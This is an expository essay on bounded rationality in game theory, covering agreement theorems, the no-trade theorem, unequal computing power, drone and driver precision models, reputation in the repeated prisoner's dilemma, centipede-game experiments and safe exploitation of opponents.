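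Perfect Bayesians with a common prior cannot predict which way they will disagree. In Aaronson's example, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers existing by 2050 at 5 percent, and Alice puts it at 90 percent. After telling Bob her estimate, Alice should expect his new one to be 90 percent on average, though few people enter an argument expecting this.

One might blame a mixture of different evidence and imperfect calculation. Robin Hanson's *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003) argues that different evidence cannot be the fundamental reason. Hanson's agents want to be Bayesians with a common prior but make errors because their computing power is limited. In simplified form, the argument runs as follows:

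1. Take all the situations in which Rowena and Colin agree that her estimate is higher than his. Suppose that hers averages 70 percent in these situations and his 50 percent.
2. Without errors, both averages would equal the average probability under the common prior, whatever private evidence each of them had. At least one of them must therefore make errors that do not average out.
3. Each has tried to correct for any known bias, so each expects their own errors to average about zero. Each must then believe that the other is off by about 20 points.
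4. The average error covers all these situations together, so evidence about which one they are in has no bearing on it. Rowena and Colin disagree about a calculation.

Hanson, in *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, compares this to two people who agree on the size of a gold coin and the price of gold, but value the coin differently because they use different approximations to π. Both have the same evidence about the coin. The theorem applies only if both recognise their disagreement and see these implications of their own fallibility. It also assumes a common prior, so different priors can still cause lasting disagreement. Hanson leaves open whether it is rational to agree to disagree about a calculation.

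More recently, *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces Bayesian updating with a less demanding condition, a kind of calibration. In its example, a doctor and a predictive model discuss a new patient every day. If the model predicts a 30 percent chance of an outcome after the doctor has predicted 50 percent, the outcome must occur in 30 percent of such cases. The doctor's replies to the model must meet the same condition. Existing algorithms can make a model meet it approximately.

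If both parties are calibrated in this way, they agree within Aaronson's bound on all but a share δ of days, and longer conversations produce more accurate predictions. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the bound is 1,000 rounds. If they exchange only recommended actions, such as which treatment to give, it falls to 1/(εδ), or 100 rounds. These guarantees require many days of interaction. They also require the doctor to be calibrated, which is demanding for a person.

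*Collaborative Prediction* (2025) adds conditions under which parties who agree also combine their information, instead of settling on ½ as in the coin example. Each party needs to learn only from its own data and exchanges only predictions. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) extends Aaronson's protocol for agents with limited computing power to many people and AI agents and to many questions at once. It does not require a common prior, the assumption that Aaronson blamed. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows, however, that two parties who exchange their opinions of the best action may need arbitrarily many bits to agree, even in games where another method requires little communication.

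### Why private information should not lead to trade

Suppose a share is worth the same to Rowena and Colin, and its value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Only Rowena knows the value, and she offers to sell the share for 40. She profits only if it is worth less than 40, so her offer implies an average value of 20, and Colin should refuse. The same problem arises at any price.

Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general no-trade theorem in 1982. If rational people share a common prior and have no other reason to trade, receiving private information will not lead them to trade. If it were common knowledge that two such people wanted to trade, each would have to expect to gain from the same exchange. But averaged over the situations in which they trade, one person's gain is the other's loss, so they cannot both expect to gain.

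People do trade for other reasons, such as needing cash or wanting to reduce risk, and those with different priors may bet against each other. Limited reasoning can also lead to trade. A cursed buyer, who overlooks what Rowena's offer reveals, still values the share at 50 and buys it for 40. In this example, Colin lacks information and so refuses to trade unless he also reasons badly.

*The Wisdom of a Confused Crowd* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2019) points out a consequence for prediction markets, where people bet on future events. If the traders were Bayesians with the same prior and model of the world, the theorem implies that they would not trade. If they are not, it is no longer obvious that the market's prices combine what they know.

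### Trade from equal computing power

*Will AI Trade?* (Li and Deng, 2025) removes private information and limits only computing power. Each player commits to a pattern of actions that repeats forever, and receives the average payoff. A player's computing power is the length of pattern it can use, and in the main model players must use the full length.

Suppose Rowena's patterns have length 2 and Colin's have length 3 in matching pennies. The winner of each round gets 1 and the loser nothing. If Rowena repeats heads, tails and Colin repeats heads, tails, tails, the play repeats every six rounds:

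| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rowena** | H | T | H | T | H | T |
| **Colin** | H | T | T | H | T | T |
| **Winner** | Rowena | Rowena | Colin | Colin | Colin | Rowena |

Each position in Rowena's pattern meets each position in Colin's exactly once, so only the frequencies of heads and tails matter, as with mixed strategies. Rowena could raise her average from ½ to at most ⅔, by always showing tails, and Colin cannot raise his. With longer patterns, the possible gain can shrink towards zero.

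If both patterns have the same length, each position in one always meets the same position in the other. One player must average ½ or less, and that player could win every round by choosing the right reply to each position in the other's pattern. Li and Deng consider players whose power grows without limit while the relative difference between them shrinks to zero. They prove that such players can approach an equilibrium in every finite two-player game if and only if, from some point on, their power is never exactly equal.

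They interpret equilibrium as no trade, and failure to reach it as trade. On this reading, agents trade because they are too similar, whereas the usual explanation is that they hold different beliefs. But nobody exchanges anything in matching pennies, so the result relates to the no-trade theorem only by analogy.

It also depends heavily on the rule that players must use all their power. In the example, Colin could win every round by repeating tails, heads, but the rule doesn't allow him a pattern of length 2. His pattern doesn't have to be complicated, since tails, tails, tails counts as a pattern of length 3. Players could upset the equilibrium by matching the length of a weaker opponent's pattern, and the rule prevents this.

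Li and Deng relax the rule by letting players use any length up to their maximum. A difference in power, however large, then no longer leads to equilibrium in matching pennies, because one of the players can always gain at least ⅓ by switching. If the player with the longer pattern wins less than two thirds of the rounds, they can adopt the opponent's length and win all of them. Otherwise the opponent wins at most a third, and can raise this to at least two thirds by reversing every action.

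Both versions also require the players to commit to definite patterns. If each could toss a fair coin once and show the result forever, both would average ½ and neither could gain by switching. The players in this model know everything about the game, so they fail to reach equilibrium only because of a limit on what they can do. In matching pennies, the limit is that they cannot randomize. Halpern and Pass's rock-paper-scissors similarly has no equilibrium when randomizing lowers a player's payoff.

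## Playing against a stronger or weaker reasoner

Differences in ability affect how each player should play as well as who earns more. A player who knows an opponent is weak can try to exploit the weakness, while one who only suspects it has to allow for being wrong.

### Drones that swap places

Xu, Pushp and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Making Among Bounded Rational Agents*, ran an early test with robots of unequal ability. Six or eight simulated drones each had to swap places with the drone opposite, 6 metres away, without colliding. The straight routes all crossed in the middle. Each drone's plan could move only a limited distance, measured by KL divergence, from a default policy of flying at random. This limit leads to the logit rule, with a precision β for each drone. They planned as follows:

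1. Each drone starts with a guess about how the others will fly.
2. One drone draws 500,000 flight plans at random from its default policy.
3. It gives each plan a weight of exp(β × payoff), given the others' expected paths, and adopts the weighted average as its new plan. A plan worth 20 more than another gets 1.2 times the weight at β = 0.01, 2.7 times at 0.05 and 13 times at 0.13.
4. The other drones do the same, and the cycle repeats. After ten cycles the plans had usually stopped changing, which makes them approximately a quantal response equilibrium.

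Xu and colleagues set β to 0.05 for all the drones but one, and varied that drone's β from 0.01 to 0.13. At 0.01, it climbed to avoid the others and flew further than they did. At 0.05, all the drones flew about equally far. At 0.13, it took an almost straight path and forced the others to give way. However, a more precise drone would probably fly straighter even in an empty room, so the distances do not show how much it gained from the others giving way.

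A high β also requires more computation. When the drones could evaluate only a few flight plans, groups with a higher β flew longer routes. A likely reason is that a high β puts nearly all the weight on the best few plans, and in a small sample even those may be poor. Xu and colleagues also flew real drones, but gave them all the same β.

### Estimating an unknown precision

Every drone in the simulations knew every other drone's β, but a robot among people has to estimate it. Robotics researchers call this an inverse game. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) defines the term as inferring unknown features of a game, such as other agents' objectives, from observations. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every payoff, so unless a robot assumes something about a driver's payoffs, it can't tell from the driver's choices whether the driver is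 careless or just doesn't mind losing a few seconds.

*EvoQRE* (Pham, Tran and colleagues, 2026) estimated β from recordings of human driving. Each driver's payoffs depend on how the others drive, which depends on β, so the researchers had to solve the game again for every candidate value. The best estimate averaged 7.2 but varied with the situation, from about 5.4 for left turns across traffic to 9.1 for merging on a motorway. Simulated traffic scored slightly better for realism when each driver had a different β. These estimates describe drivers in general, so a car can't learn from them how precise the driver in front is.

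*Game Theoretic Decision Making by Actively Learning Human Intentions* (2023) treats another driver's β and depth of reasoning as hidden parts of the state in a POMDP, so a self-driving car can update its beliefs about them during the encounter. In *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games*, Armstrong, Park and colleagues (2024) estimate how far ahead each agent plans. This made their models of behaviour 33 percent more accurate in tests that included recordings of people walking, cycling and driving.

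A robot that is still unsure can plan for several possibilities. In the simulations of *Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2023), a robot was unsure of a person's goal. Planners that relied on a single prediction failed significantly more often than the others, all of which failed less than 1 percent of the time. The best planner also allowed for what it would soon learn, so it avoided unnecessary braking. Relying on a single guess about the person's precision, β, also carries a similar risk.

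### A reputation for being irrational

Doubt about an opponent's rationality can make even two fully rational players cooperate. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) studies a game with a known last round. Rowena is rational, but Colin thinks there is a small chance, δ, that she can only play tit-for-tat. Both can count the rounds, unlike the players in Neyman's result, who have no memory to spare for counting.

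Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds, the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and δ is 10 percent:

1. Colin can cooperate until Rowena defects and then defect for good. If she plays tit-for-tat, he gets 300. If not, the worst case is that she defects at once, which leaves him with 99. He can therefore expect at least 0.1 × 300 + 0.9 × 99 ≈ 119, compared with 100 from mutual defection throughout.
2. If Rowena departs from tit-for-tat, Colin learns that she is rational. Backward induction then applies, and both defect in every remaining round.
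3. By defecting while Colin cooperates, Rowena would gain 2 points at once but lose his cooperation for the rest of the game. If enough rounds remain, she does better by playing tit-for-tat.

With these payoffs, Kreps and colleagues' proof implies that Rowena plays exactly like tit-for-tat as long as more than 2 + 6/δ rounds remain, which is 62 rounds when δ is 10 percent. The threshold does not depend on the length of the game, so in a game of 1,000 rounds she plays this way for at least the first 938. The true threshold may be much lower. In one case, Colin is certain to face tit-for-tat and should defect only in the last round, but the proof still allows for defection in the last ten.

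Even if Colin knows that Rowena is rational, but she isn't sure that he knows, she still plays tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving him. He pretends to be deceived because he gains from cooperating too. The same holds for further layers of doubt, so cooperation until near the end remains rational as long as Rowena's rationality is not common knowledge.

The type of doubt matters, though. If Colin suspects only that Rowena prefers mutual cooperation to defecting while he cooperates, and his own payoffs are common knowledge, both defect throughout. If each has this doubt about the other, they can cooperate, but permanent defection is also an equilibrium.

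In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation model directly in an experiment, and it seemed to predict behaviour well. Its predictions have been less accurate in the centipede game.

### The centipede game

Backward induction implies that the first player in the centipede game should take the money at once instead of passing. In the four-move version, the player who takes gets $4 at turn 1, $8 at turn 2, $16 at turn 3 and $32 at turn 4, and the other gets a quarter as much. If both always pass, the first player gets $64 and the second gets $16.

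McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, explained why people pass by assuming that players believe a few others are altruists. Suppose everyone knows that 5 percent of players always pass and the rest are selfish. Leaving out the random errors that McKelvey and Palfrey also allowed for, the equilibrium works like this:

1. At turn 4, a selfish B takes, because $32 is more than $16.
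2. At turn 3, A can take $16 or pass, which leads to $64 if B is an altruist and $8 if not. A is indifferent if the chance of an altruist is one in seven.
3. That chance starts at 5 percent and rises when B passes at turn 2. If selfish Bs pass 32 percent of the time, it rises to exactly one in seven.
4. A selfish B is willing to do this if A passes at turn 3 one time in seven.
5. At turn 1, A knows that B will pass 35 percent of the time in all. Passing is worth 0.65 × 2 + 0.35 × 16 = $6.90, so A passes.

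Because 5 percent of players are altruists, every selfish A passes at turn 1 and nearly a third of selfish Bs pass at turn 2.

Of McKelvey and Palfrey's 662 games, 37 ended at the first turn and 23 went to the end. EconPort, a website on experimental economics, gives the rates for each version of the game. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij later tested a six-move version on chess players, who are used to reasoning backwards. Levitt, List and Sadoff did the same in *Checkmate* (2009).

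| Players | First player takes at once |
|---|---|
| Students, four moves | 7% |
| Students, six moves | 1% |
| Students, higher stakes | 15% |
| Chess players, Palacios-Huerta and Volij | 69% |
| Chess players, Levitt and colleagues | 4% |

All 26 Grandmasters who moved first in Palacios-Huerta and Volij's experiment took the money at once, but none of the 16 in Levitt and colleagues' experiment did. In the first experiment, chess players took the money less often against students than against other chess players, while students took it about ten times as often against chess players as against other students. Both groups apparently adjusted to the ability they expected in their opponents.

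Levitt and colleagues also had their subjects play a game in which two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins. The second player can win by always bringing the total to a multiple of ten. Fifteen people played this game and a harder variant without a mistake. Ten of them moved first in the centipede game, and all ten passed. Passing was the better choice given how the others played, since first players who passed earned $44.85 on average, compared with $4 for taking. Their passing therefore does not show that they failed to reason backwards. However, of the players who reached the last turn, 37 percent passed even though it cost them $64.

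The case for altruists weakened when McKelvey, Palfrey and Mark Fey ran a version of the game in which the total stays the same and starts evenly divided. Altruists have no reason to pass in this version, but Engineering & Science's *Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994) reports that over half of the games still went beyond the first move. The three researchers found that QRE could explain both sets of results. *Non-Equilibrium Play in Centipede Games* (2016), by Iriberri, Kovarik and Garcia-Pola, compared the explanations on 16 versions of the game. Level-k reasoning fitted some people and QRE fitted others, while the reputation model added little. The subjects chose complete plans and saw no results, so they could not build a reputation from one game to the next.

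### Exploiting a weakness safely

Suppose Rowena has watched Colin play 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, in which he chose Rock 15 times. She models him as playing Rock half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. With 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, Paper then has an expected payoff of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round. But if she always plays Paper and her model is wrong, Colin could beat her every time with Scissors. She can also choose something in between:

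| Rowena's mix of Rock, Paper, Scissors | Average gain if the model is right | Largest average loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0 | 0 |
| ⅓, ½, ⅙ | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| ⅓, ⅔, 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

If she drops Scissors but still plays Rock a third of the time, she gets two thirds of the possible gain and risks a third of the possible loss, because Rock beats the Scissors that Colin might play against her Paper. Dropping Rock too is worthwhile only if she is more than 89 percent sure of her model, assuming the worst case if the model is wrong.

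Thirty rounds are not much evidence, since a player who chose evenly would play Rock at least 15 times in about 4 percent of such samples. Colin may also be playing Rock as bait. He loses nothing on average by doing this while Rowena plays evenly. Once she always plays Paper, he loses an average of 0.25 per round of bait, and a single round of Scissors makes up for four such rounds.

*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) describes safe exploitation as trying to profit from an opponent's mistakes while guaranteeing at least the value of the game on average. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0, and any uneven mix could average less, so Rowena has no safe way to begin exploiting Colin. In other games, an opponent loses points by making certain mistakes even against equilibrium play. If Colin sometimes forfeited a round by moving too late,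 Rowena would gain a point without risk and could then stake it on one round of Paper.

In large games such as no-limit poker, players can't compute an exact equilibrium to fall back on. In *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual standard of safety is too strict for such games, because even a strategy that doesn't try to exploit anyone may be exploitable. In *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) judges that algorithms for exploiting opponents have so far had quite limited success in games with hidden information.

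### When a limit helps

Being unable to reconsider can serve as a commitment. Suppose two robots reach a narrow doorway from opposite sides. If one goes and the other waits, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. If both wait, they get nothing, and if both go, they collide and lose 4 each. Colin's robot cannot stop once it has set off, and Rowena's robot has the information to predict this. Rowena's robot should wait, since 1 is better than −4, so Colin's less flexible robot gets 3.

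Colin can gain by making his robot look unable to stop, even if it can. If Colin's robot goes with probability x, going is worth 3 − 7x to Rowena's robot and waiting is worth x, so Rowena's robot should wait whenever x is above ⅜. If it estimates a 40 percent chance that Colin's robot cannot stop, it should wait regardless of what Colin's robot would do if it could stop.

Any advantage from being limited depends on the limit and on whether the other side can detect it. If neither robot can stop, they collide. A robot that can only wait lets the other go first every time. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, the drone with the low β took a detour even though the others knew its β, because a low β made its flight less precise without committing it to the direct route.

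In the three-round Prisoner's Dilemma, a limited player can score more than a rational player would and still score less than the opponent. Two rational players get 3 each. A player who can only play tit-for-tat gets 6 against a rational opponent, who gets 11. A player who can only cooperate gets 0, and the rational opponent gets 15.

In a two-player zero-sum game, a visible limit on a player's choices never helps against an opponent who responds optimally, because it cannot raise the average payoff the player can guarantee, and the opponent can keep the player from averaging more. In matching pennies, someone who can only show heads loses every round to such an opponent.
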